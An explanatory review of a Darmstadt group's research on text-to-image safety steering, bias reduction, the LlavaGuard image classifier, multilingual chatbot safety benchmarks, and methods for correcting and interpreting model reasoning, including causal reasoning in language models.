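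The researchers also generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, with prompts such as "japanese body". More than 75% of the images for Japan contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The bias was in the training data too, where about 90% of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" were explicit. SLD's strong setting reduced the figure for Japan to 12% and the average to about 9%. Countries whose images contained the most nudity before still tended to have the most afterwards (a correlation of 0.52), so SLD weakened the bias without removing it.

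Stable Diffusion 2.0 made it possible to compare SLD with filtering the data, because its developers had removed sexual images before training. Without SLD, nudity in the country test was 12%, compared with 36% for version 1.4, but the overall I2P score was practically unchanged at 40%. Adding SLD reduced the two figures to 6% and 10%. The versions also differ in the component that processes the prompt, so filtering may not explain all of the difference between them, but the results suggest that the two methods work best together. The results also weaken the argument for leaving sexual images in the data, since SLD still worked well on a model trained on far fewer of them.

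SLD is available in a popular open-source library, as Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes, and other researchers have built it into newer safety methods. But it is optional, so anyone running an open model can leave it out. Other groups have since shown that determined users can defeat this type of protection even when it is switched on.

### Gender stereotypes

The same kind of steering can change who appears in a picture. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images for 150 occupations with 1.83 million pictures from LAION-5B and found that the model exaggerated the data's gender bias for 56% of the occupations, matched it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Its method steers each image towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, with a 50% chance of each. This brought the typical share of women to within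 four percentage points of half, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female, though some occupations stayed outside that range. An automated classifier judged gender from faces, as either male or female. Users can also set another ratio, such as 70 to 30, so people have to decide what counts as fair. A later study, which Friedrich published at the ACL language-technology conference in 2025, found that multilingual image models also have gender biases, that these differ between languages, and that rewording the prompt in neutral terms helps little, which is a reason to prefer steering the model directly.

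### Checking images with LlavaGuard

Q16 uses a fixed definition of inappropriate content and cannot explain its decisions. The group tried to fix both problems with LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), a model that takes an image together with a written safety policy. The policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty, and lists what each category forbids and allows. The model returns a rating (safe or unsafe), the relevant category and a short explanation. The group presented LlavaGuard in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

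Users can change the policy without retraining the model. A medical site might allow nudity, and a country where cannabis is legal might allow pictures of it. To teach the model to follow such changes, the researchers took images that broke a rule, rewrote the policy to permit that category of content, and relabeled the images "safe".

On 824 test examples, the larger of two LlavaGuard models reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8%. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on safe images and on unsafe ones, so a model that classifies everything as safe gets 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 72.9%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 50.3% because it classified nearly everything as safe. LlavaGuard had an advantage because the same team labelled its training images and the test images under the same policy, while the other models had to apply the policy without that training. Newer general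 models would probably do better than GPT-4o.

The test of whether models follow a changed policy is less convincing. Helff and colleagues report it as part of a combined score, which implies that LlavaGuard got about 89% of the changed cases right and GPT-4o about 82%. But the correct answer in all these cases is "safe", so Llama Guard got nearly all of them right without using the policy. A better test would also include changes that make a permitted image forbidden.

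Outside the test set, people agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings and 81% of its explanations. But the explanations may have little to do with how LlavaGuard reaches a decision. The researchers created the training examples by giving a model the correct rating and having it generate an explanation, so LlavaGuard learned to write plausible justifications.

The researchers also ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs. It rated about 20,000 as unsafe, roughly half as many as Q16 had flagged. They checked some of the images by hand and concluded that Q16 had often failed to distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from problematic ones. Q16 was also one of the two tools used to evaluate SLD, so the same errors may have affected those results.

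LlavaGuard's flexibility can be misused. The researchers warn that someone could write a policy to suppress political topics or content from minorities, or use the model to collect unsafe images instead of removing them.

### From images to chatbots

The group's work on chatbots has focused more on measuring safety than on improving it. In 2024 Friedrich, Schramowski and Kersting helped create ALERT, a benchmark of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from language models. M-ALERT followed in December 2024, with about 15,000 prompts each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

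Models were often safe in one language and unsafe in another. Llama 3.2, for example, gave many unsafe answers about tax crime in Italian but not in the other languages. A developer who tests only in English would miss this. Prompts about cannabis and propaganda drew unsafe answers from most models in all five languages. The cannabis result depends partly on how the benchmark defines "unsafe", because it applies one standard everywhere even though cannabis laws vary. LlavaGuard's editable policy handles such differences better.

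Friedrich also co-authored AILuminate, a 2025 benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice, and gives each system one of five grades. The benchmark has so many contributors that it is hard to say how much of it comes from Darmstadt.

### Safety work at Adobe and Meta

There is little public evidence that Brack and Friedrich have continued this research at their new employers. The safety papers on Friedrich's selected list, including the two from 2025 on LlavaGuard and gender stereotypes, came from his time in Darmstadt, and the only 2026 entry is the paper on video physics. It is unconfirmed whether Brack has published anything on safety since joining Adobe. Both may be doing safety work that their companies do not publish. Their research on controlling image models could also be useful for safety even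 when that is not its purpose, since SLD itself is a way of editing images.

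## Can people see, check and correct a model's reasons?

People can see, check and correct a model's reasons to some extent. In Darmstadt's experiments, correcting a model's explanations made it rely less on misleading clues and do better on tests without those clues. But the researchers simulated most of the corrections, and their later methods for large language models do more to show what a model uses than to let an ordinary user change it. Zečević and Dhami asked the more basic question of whether language models understand causes at all.

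### Correcting an explanation

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is meant to catch and fix it. The model predicts a label and shows which parts of the input it relied on, and a person checks both. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not matter, and the model trains again with that correction. Stefano Teso and Kersting proposed the basic loop in 2019, and *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) developed it further.

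One way to pass on the correction is to add copies of the example in which the irrelevant part is random but the label stays the same. This works with any type of model. For neural networks, the researchers can instead add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, it is

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (A × g)²

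Here g measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in one part of the image. A is 1 where the person marked that part as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 20, a marked part with g = 0.3 adds 20 × 0.3² = 1.8 to the loss, while an unmarked part with the same g adds nothing. The network can therefore reduce its loss by no longer responding to the marked parts.

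The main test was on sugar beet. Biologists infected plants with a fungus that causes leaf spot, cut small discs from the leaves, and put them on agar, a nutrient gel. They photographed the discs with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. Of the 2,410 samples, 1,906 were infected and 504 healthy. A neural network told them apart with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Heatmaps of the image areas it relied on showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that difference would be useless for detecting the disease in a field.

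A plant physiologist looked at the heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one judgment into a mask for every image and retrained the network. It then focused on the leaf, often on the spots themselves, and its accuracy was 95%.

That small drop is hard to interpret because the test images contained the same clue as the training images. The researchers had no test set without the clue, so they painted over the background of the test images. When they used the average colour of the background, the original network was 81% accurate and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average colour of the whole image, the original network was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, and the corrected one 82%. This is the best evidence in the study that XIL works, although the painted images don't look like real photographs.

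The correction did not fully work on ordinary colour versions of the same photographs. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network kept using some of the background. The hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that an ordinary camera does not record, so the colour images probably held too little information about the disease for the network to do without the background.

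Schramowski and colleagues also studied trust by having 106 people watch an AI apparently learn a simple rule about black-and-white images. Everyone saw the same predictions, but one group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that came to reflect the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that came to reflect a wrong one. The third group trusted the AI significantly less than the others, even though its predictions ended up 100% correct. Correct explanations did not significantly raise overall trust compared with no explanations. Participants could not correct the AI, so the study did not test whether correcting its reasons builds trust.

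The researchers acknowledged that XIL also depends on heatmaps that accurately show what the network uses. If a heatmap misses a shortcut, nobody will mark that shortcut. Penalising an inaccurate heatmap could improve the explanation without changing what the network uses.

### From pixels to concepts

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not whether it uses their colour, shape or some other property. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrated this with handwritten digits, each of which had its own colour during training. A standard network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, where the colours no longer matched the digits. In their example, the heatmap correctly highlighted the digit even though the network was using its colour. Marking pixels as irrelevant does not help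 here, because the colour and the shape are in the same pixels.

Their solution was a neuro-symbolic model with two parts. The first finds the objects in a picture and lists the size, shape, material, colour and position of each in a table. The second classifies the picture using only the table. An explanation is a set of highlighted entries, such as "colour: grey", and a person can reject "grey" for every image at once. The penalty works as before but applies to table entries instead of image regions.

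They tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with built-in false clues. In one class, for example, each scene has a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test. The table gives test accuracy for the versions with three and seven classes.

| Model | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
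| Standard network, heatmaps corrected | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-part model | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-part model, concepts corrected | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Correcting concepts gave the best results in both versions. Correcting heatmaps did almost nothing with three classes but added nearly five points with seven, so it is more useful than the paper suggests.

In this experiment, Stammer and colleagues simulated an unusually well-informed user, whose feedback gave the model the true rule for each class and so told it exactly which attributes matter. They also tried a more realistic correction, the single instruction never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53% to 84%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so the model probably got worse at the other two classes. The first part of the model had also learned its attributes from labelled scenes of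 the same kind. For medical scans or street scenes, someone would first have to choose the concepts and label them.

Stammer now studies which building blocks suit which reasoning task at the Max Planck Institute, a question that follows directly from this work. What results he has published from there is unconfirmed. A 2025 paper on reasoning with a language model's internal features lists the institute as his affiliation, but according to a footnote, he did his part of the work while in Darmstadt.

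### Finding the words that mattered

The usual way to find out which parts of an input mattered is to work backwards through the network and calculate how sensitive the output is to each part. This requires storing the activations from the forward run, which can more than double the memory needed, a practical problem for large language models. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) avoids the backward pass. Deiseroth and two of his co-authors worked at Aleph Alpha, which had an interest in explaining large models efficiently.

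AtMan relies on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to set how much each token draws on the others. A token is a word, part of a word or, in models that accept pictures, a patch of an image. AtMan multiplies one token's attention scores by 0.1 in every layer and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. It then restores that token and repeats the process with the next. The token whose suppression lowers the output's likelihood the most ranks as the most influential.

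In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the output to explain is "fries". The model's loss for "fries" starts at 1.72, a probability of about 18%. Turning down "burgers" raises the loss to 14.2, the highest for any token and a probability of less than one in a million. "Turning down" is slightly inaccurate, because multiplying an attention score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, which reduces attention if the score was positive but increases it if it was negative. The method still works well in tests.

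An object in an image, such as a panda, covers many patches, so hiding one changes little because the model can still use the rest. For images, AtMan therefore also reduces the model's attention to patches whose embeddings are similar to that of the chosen one.

The researchers tested the text version of AtMan on questions about short passages in which people had marked the answer. They measured precision, which is how well a method's top-ranked tokens matched the marked ones. AtMan scored 73.7%, roughly equal to the 72.7% of the best competing method, a backward method designed for this type of model. Two more general methods scored about 50%. For images, the researchers compared AtMan's rankings with people's outlines of the objects. AtMan was clearly better here, scoring 65.5% against 60.5% for the best alternative.

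AtMan's main advantage is that it needs only about as much memory as running the model normally. With a model of 34 billion parameters, the backward method did not fit on an 80-gigabyte graphics card. AtMan is slower, because it runs the model once per token. Explaining a whole image took one to three seconds, about ten times as long as the backward method, though the runs can take place in parallel.

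These tests measure whether an explanation points to where people see the answer, which is not necessarily where the model found it. Deiseroth and colleagues saw slightly lower scores with larger models and suggested that more complex explanations might be the reason. AtMan partly guards against this mismatch by changing what the model attends to and observing the effect. It also lets a user change the model's output by raising or lowering its attention to a word in the prompt. But that affects only one response, whereas XIL changes the model itself.

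### Giving internal features a name

AtMan ranks the parts of an input but does not show how the model represents them. To study this, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name, but ordinary training does not guarantee that any particular concept gets its own feature.

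Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserved features for chosen concepts in advance. Their autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations as usual, but it is also trained on labelled examples to move a reserved feature towards 1 when its concept is present and towards 0 when it is absent. The approach grew out of the group's earlier method, SCAR, which tied a feature to a labelled concept such as toxicity. Brack, Deiseroth, Schramowski and Kersting also co-wrote the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

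They also proposed a score for how well a single feature captures a single concept:

score = a × (local + global) / 2

Here a is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects the concept. "Local" is twice the drop in accuracy when that feature is removed and the next best is used instead. "Global" is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more features. A perfect feature scores 1 because it always detects the concept, accuracy falls to chance without it, and adding other features brings no gain. For one standard autoencoder, a was 0.75, local was 0.10 and global was 0.79, which gives a score of about 0.33.

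The researchers ran existing text datasets through Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and trained both kinds of autoencoder on its activations. The average score over toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 types of private information was 0.27 with the standard autoencoder and 0.52 with the guided one. The guided autoencoder's best single feature detected its concept 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the standard one, which needed 41 features on average to do as well as the guided one. The score for toxicity improved least, from 0.26 to 0.37, probably because toxicity covers several things, such as insults and threats.

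Low scores are harder to interpret. A feature that does no better than chance has a = 0.5 and local = 0, and if adding more features does not help, global = 1. The formula then gives 0.25, almost the same as the standard autoencoder's 0.27, although its best feature was right 70% of the time. The comparison also favours the guided version, which was trained on labels for exactly these concepts.

Researchers disagree more widely about what such a score should measure. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, argues that researchers use several tests for whether a feature has a single meaning, and that a feature can pass one and fail another. For example, a feature may reliably detect toxic text but play no part in producing it. The Darmstadt score measures only detection, so the steering experiments are an important complement.

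In those experiments, the researchers added or subtracted a feature's direction while the model was writing. Their success rate averages a classifier's rating of the concept with another language model's rating of the writing. For reducing toxicity, the rate was 0.98 with the guided autoencoder, 0.95 with the standard one, 0.97 with two simpler steering methods and 0.89 without steering. The guided autoencoder's lead over the simpler methods was larger for Shakespearean style, where it scored 0.72 and the best of them scored 0.66. *AxBench* (2025), an outside benchmark with 500 concepts, had found that simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoders. The standard autoencoder's results fit that finding, and the guided one's results suggest that labels can close the gap, at least for concepts chosen and labelled in advance.

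Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, added logic to these features. Current members of the lab wrote the paper with Stammer, Friedrich and Brack, and it is close to what Kersting described to journalists in 2026. The system treats active features as statements and applies human-written rules to them, so that "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" together imply "Golden Gate Bridge". It can then steer the model towards that conclusion. On puzzles that take five steps of deduction, Llama 3.1 8B scored 95% with the system and 50% without it, while GPT-4o scored 66%. But the system was given the puzzle's rules in logical form and a rule engine did the deduction, so this is not evidence that the language model itself reasons better. On a safety test, where rules labelled text unsafe if it contained any of 14 kinds of harm, average accuracy rose from 58% with single features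 to 83%. Accuracy on misinformation was only 62%, because the autoencoder had no good features for it. Users can at least read these rules and change them without retraining anything.

### Causal parrots

All these methods assume that a model has reasons worth inspecting. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig, Dhami and Kersting argued that when a language model explains why something happens, it may only be repeating what people have written.

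They based the argument on structural causal models, the standard mathematical description of cause and effect. Such a model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. A simple one for air temperature T in degrees Celsius at a height of h kilometres is

T = 15 − 6.5h + random variation

This equation describes what happens if someone intervenes. Carrying a thermometer one kilometre up a mountain lowers the reading by about 6.5 degrees, but heating the thermometer does not move it down the mountain. Data on height and temperature alone show that the two are correlated, but not which one causes the other.

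A language model can answer "Does altitude affect temperature?" without anything like this equation, because people have written the answer down many times. Zečević and colleagues described this with a "meta structural causal model", whose variables contain causal facts about other systems. One variable could contain the fact that altitude affects temperature. Text written by people who know such facts contains correlations between them, which a language model can learn like any other pattern in text. The researchers conjectured that a language model relies on these correlations whenever it answers a causal question correctly. They interpreted their tests as evidence that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts from text.

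The paper's unqualified claim that language models "cannot be causal" is stronger than its argument supports. Weak test results do not show whether a model is bad at reciting or bad at reasoning, and results from 2023 models are weak evidence about what later models can do. Text also contains much information about interventions, including reports of experiments, repair manuals and accounts of what went wrong. A network that has to predict all of this text might do better by learning how the underlying systems work than by memorising each statement, and the conjecture does not rule this out.

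A fairer test would describe an invented system with made-up variables and ask what happens when someone changes one of them. No training text contains the answer, so a model could not succeed by reciting it. How well the leading models of 2026 do on such tests is unconfirmed. As agents, these models can experiment by changing a program and running it to see what happens. This gives them a source of causal knowledge that a model trained only on text lacked in 2023. It is therefore much harder to argue that they can only repeat other people's causal claims, though this does not prove that they build a causal model of what they observe.

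*Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024), a survey that cites the Darmstadt paper, covers attempts to use language models to work out which variables cause which. A model that only recites what it has read is good enough for some purposes. If the answer is already in the medical literature, for example, the model saves researchers time. The danger is greatest for new questions, where a recited answer may sound as confident as a correct one.

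### When causes change

Dhami's later work with Willig and Kersting is about causal models themselves. An ordinary causal model treats the relations between variables as fixed, but in many systems they change. Fertiliser helps a plant up to a point and then harms it, and a thermostat responds to room temperature only when it is switched on.

*Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduces "meta-causal models" for systems whose causal relations change. Ordinary causal graphs show only whether one variable affects another. Meta-causal models also give each relation a type, such as helpful or harmful, and describe what makes the type change.

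This can change the answer to who or what is responsible. Suppose agent A follows agent B around. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from B's position to A's position, so B appears to be the cause of where A goes. But the arrow exists only because A has a policy of following B. The paper writes this as

A's policy → (B's position → A's position)

and treats A's policy as the root cause. An ordinary analysis, which considers only the relations between the positions, would miss it. The same distinction could matter in an investigation of an accident involving two automated vehicles, where one reacted to the other because of how its developers had programmed it.

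The subject and the collaborators both come from Darmstadt. His Eindhoven group's focus on uncertainty suits the problem of detecting from incomplete data when a relation has switched, but there is too little evidence to say that he has started a separate line of research there.
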